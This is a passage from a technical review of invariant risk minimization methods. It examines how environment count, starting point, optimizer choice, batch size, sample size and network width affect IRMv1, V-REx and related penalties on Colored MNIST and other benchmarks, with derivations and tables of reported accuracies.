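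Choe and colleagues varied the number of environments, spreading the color-flip rates evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 and dividing the same 50,000 training images among the environments. IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. One would expect this if two environments already suffice and the added ones have flip rates between those two.

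They attribute the slight decline to smaller differences between environments. The standard deviation of the flip rates does fall, from 0.10 with two environments to 0.064 with ten. Each environment also has fewer images, but the effect of that on the penalty is better discussed with the experiments on sample size.

The versions with five and ten colors come closer to testing the threshold, since they add environmental dimensions without adding environments. IRMv1 still beat ERM by about 20 percentage points, but it fell further behind the grayscale network as the number of colors grew. This decline is consistent with the theorem, but the number of classes grew too, and Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty works less well with many outputs. A single flip rate also controlled all the colors in each environment, so they did not vary independently as the environmental features in the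 theorem can.

A proper test would put several cues in each image, let their reliability change independently, and vary the number of cues and environments separately. A brief search found no network experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this. The closest recent result is for linear regression. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds five environments one at a time, and the third reverses the sign of every environmental effect. The method identified the correct set of invariant variables more often after the third environment was added, while regression on the pooled data improved little as environments were added. This supports the idea that how environments differ matters as well as how many there are, but the experiment does not involve learned features.

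### Isolating one cause by duplicating images

Nagarajan and colleagues show a good way to connect a toy analysis to a network. They derive a cause of failure in a linear classifier, then train networks on two datasets that differ only in that cause. They study ERM without an invariance penalty, so their results cannot confirm or refute a theorem about IRM.

They ask why networks use the background even in tasks where the object's shape determines the label. A simple example shows why this is puzzling. Suppose the invariant feature equals the label, $x_{\mathrm{inv}}=y$, and the environmental feature $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The data consist of four distinct points, the corners of a square. The classifier with the largest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest training point) ignores $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ for every $p$ below 1, because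 the margin depends on where the points are and not on how often they occur. The environmental feature also adds no information about the label, since $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ already determines it.

Nagarajan and colleagues offer one explanation, which they call geometric skew. In real data, some objects are harder to classify than others, and a large group of examples contains more hard cases than a small one. A linear classifier therefore needs larger weights to separate the large group by a given margin. It can keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify the majority, where background and label agree, and the invariant feature to classify the few remaining examples.

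For example, suppose majority examples have $x_{\mathrm{inv}}=y$ and $x_{\mathrm{sp}}=y$, while minority examples are easier to recognize, with $x_{\mathrm{inv}}=3y$ and $x_{\mathrm{sp}}=-y$. A classifier that uses only $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ needs a weight of 1 to give every point a margin of at least 1. Weights of 0.5 on each feature achieve the same margin, since $0.5+0.5=1$ and $1.5-0.5=1$, but the weight vector has length 0.71 rather than 1. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background as much weight as the object. If a test example has $x_{\mathrm{inv}}=y$ but the opposite background, its score is zero and the classifier can only guess.

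The general theorem compares the length of the weights needed for the minority alone with the length needed for all the data, using only invariant features. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two, the weight on a background feature of size 1 satisfies, in simplified form,

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\;w_{\mathrm{sp}}\;\le\;\frac1\kappa-1.$$

With $\kappa=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background is enough to misclassify a point with a margin of 1. With $\kappa=0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11. These bounds apply to linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues checked the premise indirectly for networks by measuring how far a network's weights move from their starting values during training. The distance generally grew with the number of training images.

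A statistical skew, their other explanation, comes from the frequency of the examples and the slowness of gradient descent. On the four corner points the environmental feature should eventually become irrelevant, but the first steps of training push its weight up in proportion to $2p-1$. Under the exponential loss, the weights after training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate, for small steps) satisfy

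$$w_{\mathrm{inv}}+w_{\mathrm{sp}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\mathrm{inv}}-w_{\mathrm{sp}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

For $p=0.9$, the ratio of $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ to $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is 0.46 at $t=10$, 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ and still 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. As in the XOR model, well-classified examples contribute little gradient, so gradient descent is extremely slow to correct for the spurious weight it learned early in training.

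Real datasets usually have both skews. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with an environmental feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. This control dataset has neither skew. They then duplicated examples from the first group until it outnumbered the second by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same, and any additional reliance on the environmental feature must come from the statistical skew.

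They ran this experiment with a fully connected network on MNIST digits, where the environmental feature was a second channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The control dataset had 60,000 images and the duplicated one had 330,000. They also ran it with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using colored lines whose pattern correlated with the class. In both cases, the network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to test-time changes in the feature's brightness or its relation to the label. So the mechanism derived for a linear classifier on four points also affects deep networks.

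The linear analysis does not account for everything the networks do. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the control dataset was not fully robust to changes in the colored lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how networks learn features, which a linear analysis would miss.

The same design could test the two-bit failure of IRMv1 by changing only the label-flip rate and keeping the images, the color-flip rates and the network fixed. With the color-flip rates of the failure example, the two-bit model predicts that linear IRM has a higher test loss than ERM at a label-flip rate of 10% and a lower one at 18%. The order reverses at about 11.6%, before the color-using solution disappears at 14.6%. The split network with color as the invariant feature would be the best place to start, because it makes no errors in reading that feature that would add to the label-flip rate.

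## Experiments on starting point and optimization

The experiments described so far compared trained networks with the best solution of a toy model. Other researchers kept the data and the objective fixed and changed only the training procedure, such as the initial weights or the number of images per step. The best solution is the same in all these runs, so a theorem about it cannot explain why their results differ.

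### Random, pretrained and correct starting points

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, on the original Colored MNIST. They ran 0 to 250 epochs of ERM (an epoch is one pass through the data), then switched on the penalty at one of five weights. They chose the weight and the stopping time using test accuracy, so the results show each method at its best.

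When trained from random initialization, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. IRMv1 reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the best length of pretraining, it reached 68.9%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without color. The best length differed between methods, and too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The failure from random weights agrees with the theorem for a small convolutional network, under which a heavily penalized model learns neither feature, regardless of the number of environments. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou plotted three of the penalties for the two-bit problem and found all three low near the zero predictor, where training begins, so the problem is not specific to IRMv1. Exact optimization would avoid this failure, because at the flip rates of Colored MNIST the digit predictor has a logistic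 loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the zero predictor. An experimenter who started from random weights would see IRMv1 fail on both sides of the Gaussian threshold, and could mistake the failures below the threshold for confirmation of the linear-Gaussian theorem.

The plots also show a long, narrow valley between the ERM solution and the invariant one. In the two-bit model with squared loss, the summed IRMv1 penalty is 0.0036 at the ERM predictor, 0.013 halfway along the straight line to the digit predictor, and zero at the digit predictor. A curved route avoids this rise by increasing the weight on the digit while reducing the weight on the color. For example, the penalty is only 0.0009 at weights of 0.47 on the digit and 0.40 on the color. In the one-feature product model of Wang and colleagues, a hump in the penalty could trap training at the ERM solution. A second feature allows a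 route around the hump, but an optimizer that takes large steps can easily leave such a narrow valley.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also started six methods from the right answer, a network trained on images without color, and used the largest penalty weight in each method's range. Test accuracy still fell as the networks began to use color. The researchers suggest that the constraint may allow unwanted solutions, as Kamath and colleagues showed, or that the penalty may be too weak.

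Neither explanation works well for IRMv1 if data are unlimited. The two-bit model has no color-using solution when a quarter of the labels are flipped, and two environments are enough for a single color dimension. The penalty is also strong enough, since with the logistic loss, the minimum near the digit predictor has a color weight of about $177/\lambda$. At the penalty weight used here, $\lambda = 100{,}000$, that is 0.002, compared with 1.1 for the digit. The drift more likely comes from the finite training set, because a network that memorizes flipped labels can lower both its loss and its penalty.

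The same design could test the Gaussian theorem directly if the images contained more independent cues than environments. The theorem would then predict that even a perfectly optimized run moves away from the correct starting point.

### Starting from a richer set of features

To make training less dependent on the starting point, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou developed a procedure that collects several useful features before any penalty applies:

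1. Train a network with ERM and stop before it overfits. On Colored MNIST, it mostly learns the color.
2. Separate the training images that this network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Train a new network to minimize the larger of the two groups' losses.
3. Train a single featurizer with two linear classifiers on top, one to reproduce the predictions of each network.

The second step learns to use the digit because predicting the label from color is right for every image in one group and wrong for every image in the other, while the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups. The table gives test accuracies on Colored MNIST. In the last column, only the final classifier is trained.

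| Method | Random start | ERM pretraining | Rich features | Rich features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

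With ERM pretraining, the six penalized methods differ by up to 19 points. On frozen rich features they differ by only two points, so most of the gap after ERM pretraining came from optimization rather than from which solutions minimize each objective. Ranking methods after ERM pretraining could therefore hide the differences between objectives that the Gaussian analysis predicts. The penalties still matter on this task, since ERM reached only 35.6% on the same frozen features.

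In Colored MNIST, the right feature is the second-easiest to learn, so the procedure might work only because it supplies that feature. To test this, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou made the digit more reliable than the color. The accuracy of a method that deliberately looks for the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, while on frozen rich features V-REx reached 84.0% and IRMv1 80.3%.

The IRMv1 penalty gave no measurable benefit on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Frozen rich features raised IRMv1 from 68.6% to 78.0% and greatly reduced the variation between runs, but ERM on the same features reached 78.2%. A third round of feature discovery lowered both to about 73%, apparently because it added weaker features to a representation of fixed size.

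### Why the loss and the penalty conflict

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, compared the gradients of the training loss and the penalty during the 50 epochs after pretraining and found conflicts for all seven objectives they examined. The basic reason is that using the color lowers the training loss, so a penalty that removes the color has to raise that loss.

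In the two-bit model, the loss and penalty gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine −0.999) at the point on the curved route described above. The loss gradient is about 63 times longer, so training moves towards the digit only if the penalty weight exceeds about 63. A smaller weight leaves the network dependent on color, but a large weight applied too early stops it from learning anything.

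This conflict makes training delicate, but it does not make the invariant solution a worse optimum. It also differs from the failure in the Gaussian theorem. In the worked example with two environments, the ERM solution satisfies the IRM constraint, so both gradients are zero there and training does not move the predictor. A strong conflict after pretraining therefore suggests that a network's ERM solution does not satisfy the constraint.

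V-REx can create a conflict of its own, because it can equalize the risks by raising the lower one. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses two contexts, an "anchor" with reliable supervision and another with noisier supervision. If the anchor's risk is lower by 0.5, then under the V-REx formula given earlier, raising it lowers the total objective whenever the penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds 4. The paper proposes treating the anchor's risk as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty acts only on the other context. This requires knowing which context is reliable, which the usual invariance setting does not assume.

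### What a weighted sum can miss

Chen, Zhou and colleagues treat the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. The invariant predictor is not always Pareto optimal. With two-bit environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4), the color-using solution found by Kamath and colleagues has zero IRMv1 penalty and an average squared-error loss of 0.169, compared with 0.180 for the digit predictor. No penalty weight can make the digit predictor score better than this solution. The relaxed constraint again causes the failure, so exact optimization would not remove it.

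A weighted sum can also miss a solution that is Pareto optimal. Suppose three predictors have these losses and penalties:

| Predictor | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

A beats B at every penalty weight below 1, and C beats B at every weight above 0.6, so B is not optimal at any weight. The invariant predictor can be in B's position only if its penalty is nonzero, which can happen with limited data. If its penalty is zero and it has the lowest loss among zero-penalty solutions, a large enough weight brings the optimum arbitrarily close to it. The infinite-data theorems about the exact constraint therefore do not cover this problem.

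Chen, Zhou and colleagues add the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 and call the combination IRMX. They prove that in the two-bit model the combined constraints leave only the invariant predictors. Their optimizer, PAIR, first trains with ERM, then reweights the objectives at every step to move them towards a preset ratio. With the usual setting, the target is an IRMv1 penalty ten billion times smaller than the loss and a V-REx penalty a trillion times smaller.

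They tested it on the original Colored MNIST and on the version with Kamath and colleagues' flip rates, where IRMv1 should fail.

| Method | Original flip rates | Failure version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX, weighted sum | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| IRMX, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| ERM without color | 72.2% | 86.5% |

PAIR improves on the weighted sum by about two to three points, but V-REx alone accounts for most of the gain over IRMv1. PAIR's lead over V-REx is less than one point, about the size of the standard deviations.

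A regression problem gives clearer evidence of the optimizer's effect. The label is $\sin(X_1)+1$, and a second input is environmental. When the training data came from two Gaussian clouds, IRMX with fixed weights relied on the second input where it should have ignored it. PAIR, with the same objectives, almost succeeded in ignoring it there.

PAIR's average score was higher than ERM's on four of six datasets from WILDS, a collection of realistic distribution shifts, and lower on the other two. On one of those two, which contains microscope images of cells, IRMv1 had an accuracy of 8.2%, PAIR 28.8% and ERM 29.9%. The weighted sum had already reached 28.7%, so most of the improvement over IRMv1 came from adding V-REx and little came from the new optimizer.

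Neither change would help in the worked Gaussian example below the threshold, because both penalties are zero at the ERM solution. Adding V-REx can even do harm in the cause-and-effect example, where the invariant rule has unequal risks. The repair works in the two-bit model because the digit is equally reliable in every environment.

### Batch size and the fixed classifier

Most IRM experiments on Colored MNIST compute each step from all 50,000 training images. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared this with batches of 1,024. Small batches improved all seven methods they tried, raising the average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise in small batches, which helps an optimizer escape poor local solutions.

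However, the comparison changes more than the noise. The full-batch runs took 500 steps, while the small-batch runs lasted 200 epochs, or roughly 9,800 steps, and used newly tuned settings. Some of the improvement may come from longer or better-tuned training. In either case, the improvement concerns how closely a run approaches a good solution, and the optimum of the objective does not depend on batch size.

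Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also tested whether fixing the final classifier at 1.0 makes IRMv1 perform worse. Their alternative, IRMv0, trains the classifier and penalizes the gradient with respect to all its weights. With full batches, IRMv0 did worse than IRMv1 (65.4% against 67.1%). With small batches both reached about 68%, so IRMv0's disadvantage came from how it was trained.

Making a linear classifier trainable would not remove the failure in the two-bit model, because the featurizer can still output the color-using prediction as a single number, and the gradient is then zero for the trainable classifier too. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues propose another variant, BLOC-IRM, which updates a separate classifier for each environment, averages them, and penalizes the gradients at the average. On the failure version of Colored MNIST, its average accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 83.1% for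 ERM and 76.9% for IRMv1. They acknowledge the advantage over ERM is small.

### One test environment or nineteen

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST at 19 rates of disagreement between color and label, from 5% to 95%, rather than only at the usual 90%. At 90%, IRM-Game did better than Fishr, and Fishr did better than IRMv1. Below 40%, the order reversed.

A short calculation explains the reversal. Let $A$ be a fixed classifier's accuracy on images whose color agrees with the label, and $D$ its accuracy on the rest. At a disagreement rate of $\beta$, its accuracy is

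$$(1-\beta)A+\beta D,$$

a straight line in $\beta$. The 19 environments therefore measure only two quantities, the height and the slope of this line. IRM-Game had an average accuracy of 65.7% and a range of 8.8 points. Since it was the best of the three methods when color was misleading, its line must slope upwards, from about 61% to 70%. It had learned to use color in reverse. A test with reversed colors rewards this mistake, although a worst-case test over all environments would penalize it.

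*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection in text classification, where actors' names served as the shortcut. Every IRM penalty weight reduced the model's reliance on the names compared with ERM, but the largest weight reversed its response to the names in positive examples. The weight that produced the least reliance on the names did not produce the best accuracy, so choosing a weight by a single score could lead to the wrong choice.

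The straight line also allows a comparison of results on the failure version of Colored MNIST. If the averages of Zhang, Sharma and colleagues cover the same 19 environments, they imply accuracies of about 77% for ERM and 65% for IRMv1 when color disagrees 90% of the time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order, with 73.3% for ERM and 76.8% for IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues had found about equal test losses for the two methods. The two-bit model predicts 90% accuracy for both, because the classification always follows the digit. Differences in training evidently matter more in these networks than the effect the task was meant to isolate, so a lower accuracy for IRMv1 is poor evidence that its constraint caused the failure.

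### Newer penalties and the remaining dependence on pretraining

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these methods easier to train, but they still need a good starting point. On Colored MNIST, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains with ERM for the first 400 of 600 steps before applying IRM or V-REx. It recommends such pretraining as a probable replacement for more delicate schedules that raise the penalty during training, but bases this advice on observations from other experiments.

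*RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, found the V-REx penalty more stable than IRMv1's gradient penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues had earlier found, however, that V-REx's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell more sharply than IRMv1's as the two training environments became more alike.

A penalty can also suppress invariant features, which is the opposite problem to shortcut use. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a loss that makes different views of the same example have similar features. This raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 65.3% to 66.4% and Fishr's from 69.18% to 69.25%, gains within or close to one standard deviation. The penalty weight still stayed low for the first 190 epochs.

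Their evidence for lost features comes partly from a Gaussian simulation, in which networks responded unequally to invariant features with standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. Because these features have the same mean but differ in spread, the optimal invariant predictor would also weight them unequally, with weights from 0.8 to 2,000, so the networks' unequal responses are not necessarily a failure.

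Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the hand-tuned penalty weight with a learned one. They train a second network to set the weight so that the penalty term is as large as possible, while training the featurizer to minimize the whole objective. In a simulation with the squared-gradient penalty, this raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0%. In a task with photographs of faces, average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.9%.

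Since the penalty is never negative, the second network can always improve its objective by increasing the penalty weight, so the method resembles an automatic schedule for strengthening the constraint. The convergence proof uses steps whose total length is finite, which guarantees that the weights eventually stop moving but not that they reach a good solution. The simulation used a conventional penalty schedule through epoch 2,000 and the learned weight from epoch 2,001.

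A low training penalty is not enough either. Yoshida and Slavakis compared variants of a Bayesian form of IRM on Colored MNIST and found that the variants reached similar IRMv1 penalties in training but differed at test. Better optimization cannot solve the problem when the penalty is small on the training examples but large on new ones.

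## Sample size and networks that fit every training example

With unlimited data, a penalty that is small in training would also be small on new examples from the same environments. With finite data, a large network can make the penalty small in training but not on new examples, because it can fit every training image individually, even one with a wrong label. Unlimited data is therefore the Gaussian analyses' least realistic assumption for large networks.

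### How fitting the data removes the penalty

The margin of an example is its label, +1 or −1, times the network's score, so it is positive when the classification is correct. With the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ has loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and contributes

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

to the gradient with respect to the fixed final classifier. IRMv1 averages these contributions within each environment and squares the average. The table gives the result when all examples have the same margin.

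| Margin | Confidence in the training label | Loss | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

None of these numbers depends on which features produce the margin. Once a network confidently fits every example, the penalty has almost no effect.

On Colored MNIST with unlimited data, a predictor that uses only color, with the best average confidence, has a squared gradient of 0.0075 in each environment. The gradient is nonzero because color contradicts the label more often in one environment than in the other. If the network also memorizes the images where color contradicts the label, and reaches a margin of 10 on every image, the squared gradient falls by a factor of about 36,000. At a penalty weight of 10,000, its summed objective is then 0.004, compared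 with 1.12 for the digit predictor. A network that relies on color also has fewer exceptions to memorize than one that relies on the digit, since color contradicts about 7,500 of the 50,000 training labels and the digit contradicts about 12,500.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that a predictor with zero loss on a finite training set solves IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx, whichever features it uses. It solves IRM because no other classifier could do better in any environment. The logistic loss only approaches zero, so for that loss the result holds in the limit. The nonlinear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a specially constructed featurizer to hide its use of environmental features, but here memorizing the training set is enough.

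To test this in practice, Lin and colleagues trained networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and recorded the V-REx penalty without applying it. They also measured the share of test images whose predictions were vulnerable to a change of color. The penalty rose while the network learned the color, then fell to almost zero as it memorized the data. At that point, 60% to 70% of the predictions were still vulnerable. The penalty reached almost zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

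When the networks were then trained with the penalties switched on, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties again fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions were still vulnerable. This is unusually direct evidence of a mechanism, because the experiment tracked both the penalty and the use of color during training.

### A theorem about every interpolating classifier

Lin and colleagues' result shows that bad solutions exist, but an interpolating network might still find a good one. Wald and colleagues prove that in some Gaussian problems it cannot. Their model has two training environments and more input dimensions than examples:

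$$y=\pm1\ \text{with equal probability},\qquad x\mid y\sim\mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I\big)$$

The perpendicular vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ carry the invariant signal and the environmental signal, respectively. The number $\theta$, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the environmental signal. Only $\theta$ differs between environments. It equals 1 in the first training environment and $\theta_2$ in the second. The robust error of a linear classifier $w$ is its highest error over all values of $\theta$.

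In this model, several invariance criteria hold exactly when $w$ is perpendicular to $\mu_s$, including equal risks (as in V-REx), equal feature distributions given the label, and equal calibration across the two environments. The theorem therefore does not depend on the details of one penalty.

It holds for any two sample sizes above 65 and any required margin up to a limit, however small. The margin here is relative to the typical length of an input. There are then signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which each of these statements is true with a probability of at least 99%:

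1. **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage method, described below, achieves a robust error below any chosen target.
2. **Interpolation is attainable.** Averaging the vectors $y_ix_i$ gives a classifier that fits every training example with a positive margin.
3. **Interpolation rules out invariance.** Any learning rule that fits every training example with the required margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

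The classifier $w=\mu_c$ is invariant and fits all the data, but no learning rule can distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit the same data. For this part of the theorem, Wald and colleagues draw the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ at random, so that the right one cannot be built into the learning rule.

The proof has two main steps. First, in a high-dimensional space, any part of $w$ that is perpendicular to all the training examples is almost perpendicular to $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, so only the remaining part matters. That part is a weighted sum of the examples, $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$. The second step is to determine how small the environmental part of this sum can be if every example must have the required margin.

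A simplified version shows why it cannot be zero. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so whether $w$ fits example $i$ depends mostly on its own weight $\beta_i$, which essentially has to be positive. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights of the two environments. Then

$$\langle w,\mu_c\rangle\approx\|\mu_c\|^2\,(B_1+B_2),\qquad \langle w,\mu_s\rangle\approx\|\mu_s\|^2\,(B_1+\theta_2B_2).$$

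If $\theta_2 \ge 0$, the second expression can be zero only if $B_1$ is zero or one of the totals is negative, and the classifier would then misfit examples from that environment. The robust error is at least 50% whenever $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle \ge \langle w,\mu_c\rangle$.

Suppose the first environment has 800 examples and the second has 100, $\theta_2=0$, and $\mu_s$ is twice as long as $\mu_c$. With equal weights on all examples, the environmental part is about 3.6 times the invariant part. To bring the ratio below 1, each example in the second environment would need more than 24 times the weight of each example in the first.

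The two-stage method avoids the problem by allowing negative weights. It first fits one classifier per environment on half of the data. On the other half, it combines the two classifiers using only two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are too few to memorize that half. It also requires positive examples to have the same average score in both environments. With enough data, this forces $v_1+\theta_2v_2=0$. If $\theta_2=0.5$, the first classifier gets half the weight of the second with the opposite sign, so the environmental parts cancel and half of the invariant part remains.

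The theorem proves that such hard problems exist, not that interpolation fails in every problem. If the required margin is very small, the invariant signal must be much weaker than the environmental one, unless the first environment has enough examples to compensate. $\theta_2$ must also be above a lower limit, which is about −0.04 with 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second, and the largest allowed margin. For the theorem to cover every value down to −1, the first environment needs roughly 4,600 times as many examples as the second.

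The theorem therefore mostly covers training environments in which the environmental feature never clearly reverses, such as those of Colored MNIST. A clear reversal would let positive weights on the examples cancel the environmental part. With $\theta_2=-0.5$ in the example above, this happens if each of the 100 examples has 16 times the weight of each of the 800.

### Does IRMv1 interpolate?

The theorem applies to a penalized method only if the method fits all the data. Wald and colleagues show that IRMv1 tends to do so in linear models. On linearly separable data, they combine the logistic loss, the IRMv1 penalty and slight weight decay. As the weight decay goes to zero, the best solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Both the loss and the penalty fall as the smallest margin grows, so adding the penalty further favors large margins.

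ERM with vanishing weight decay has the same limit. Nagarajan and colleagues found that maximum-margin classifiers tend to use the background, a tendency called geometric skew, so IRMv1 should share this skew with ERM in separable linear problems. However, the limit result covers only exact minimizers, because the techniques for analysing gradient descent on ERM do not work for a nonconvex penalty.

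Simulations fill part of this gap. Wald and colleagues used the setting of the example above, with 800 and 100 training examples and $\theta_2=0$, and raised the input dimension while adjusting the noise to stay in the regime where overfitting is normally harmless. They trained ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and three other robust methods with 15 random seeds each. In low dimensions, the invariance methods clearly beat ERM on worst-case accuracy. Above roughly 100 dimensions, they began to fit all the training data and their worst-case accuracy approached that of ERM, with IRMv1 nearly matching ERM in high dimensions.

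The solutions of IRMv1 and V-REx were also close to the maximum-margin classifier. CORAL and another feature-matching method did not maximize the margin, but they still separated the training data and failed. Only the two-stage method did not fit every training example, and its worst-case accuracy improved as the dimension grew.

### The Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds that usually match the bird. A pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed weights converted each of the 4,795 training images into 512 numbers, and a random matrix followed by a ReLU converted these into between 50 and 2,500 features. They trained only a logistic regression on those features.

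The penalty in this test was meant to make the classifier miss the same share of waterbirds on both backgrounds. With fewer than about 1,000 features, it reduced the gap between backgrounds. From about 1,000 features on, the classifier fit all the training images and the penalty had no effect. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, and this reduction did not depend on the number of features.

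The penalty stopped working where the model began to fit every training example, which supports the theory. But the model was linear and was trained on random features from a fixed network. Using real images instead of Gaussian inputs brings the test closer to deep networks, but it doesn't test one, because the features were not learned. The two-stage method also differed from the one in the theorem, since both stages used the whole training set.

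### Fewer images and wider networks

Lin and colleagues did train the featurizer in their experiments. On Colored MNIST, they used a network with 390 units per hidden layer and reduced the number of training images from 50,000 to 5,000. The table gives accuracy in the test environment.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | ERM without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
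| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 is only five points better than ERM, which resembles the convergence in the linear simulation. The digits are still learnable, since the network without color loses only eight points. Widening the network had a similar effect. With 10,000 images, the accuracy of V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units.

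The networks did not have to fit every image for this to happen. With 10,000 images and the usual weight decay, IRMv1 had a training accuracy of 86.4%, just above the 85% that color and digit allow without memorization. So the dependence on sample size carries over to networks, even though they do not meet the theorem's condition of fitting every training example. The gradual weakening of the penalty explains these results better than the theorem does.

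Preventing memorization was not enough either. Ten times the usual weight decay reduced training accuracy to 65.3% but raised test accuracy only to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Early stopping added about one point.

Bayesian IRM instead changes how training measures invariance, replacing the single final classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment, then penalizes features for which an environment's own distribution predicts better in that environment than the pooled one does. Lin and colleagues argue that this comparison is harder to overfit than the gradient of a single classifier. With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM was almost as accurate at test (66.4%) as in training (66.7%), so the network had evidently stopped using the color. With all 50,000 images, it beat V-REx by less than one point,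 as one would expect if it mainly corrects for limited data.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) limits the size of the network instead. It starts from a linear model whose inputs include invariant features, environmental features and pure noise. If the environmental and noise features together outnumber the training examples, a predictor that ignores every invariant feature can reach zero loss and zero penalty, however the environments differ. New environments can then help only by adding examples, whereas in the threshold theorem they help by ruling out environmental features that look invariant by coincidence.

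Their method gives each weight of the featurizer an on-off switch and limits how many switches can be on throughout training. If the limit is too low to include enough environmental and noise features for a perfect fit, the invariant features give the lowest loss. They also state a theorem that, in the linear model, the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) describes its own finite-sample analysis of this formulation as the first correct one, which casts doubt on the earlier proof but not on the experiments.

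The next table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST with 50,000 images and three hidden layers.

| Units per layer | ERM | IRMv1 | Sparse IRMv1 | V-REx | Sparse V-REx | ERM without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9% | 59.8% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| 160 | 20.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| 390 | 22.4% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| 640 | 22.6% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 71.8% | 74.5% |

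IRMv1's accuracy peaks at 160 units, not at the smallest width. Sparse IRMv1 keeps improving with width and ends within one percentage point of the network trained without color. Sparsity alone does not explain this, because sparse ERM reached only 23.5% at 640 units. Sparsity seems to help by limiting memorization, which keeps the penalty effective.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the color from the learned features. It was correct 89% of the time with features from IRMv1 and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, with features from sparse IRMv1. A method that trains the full network before removing weights can permanently discard invariant features.

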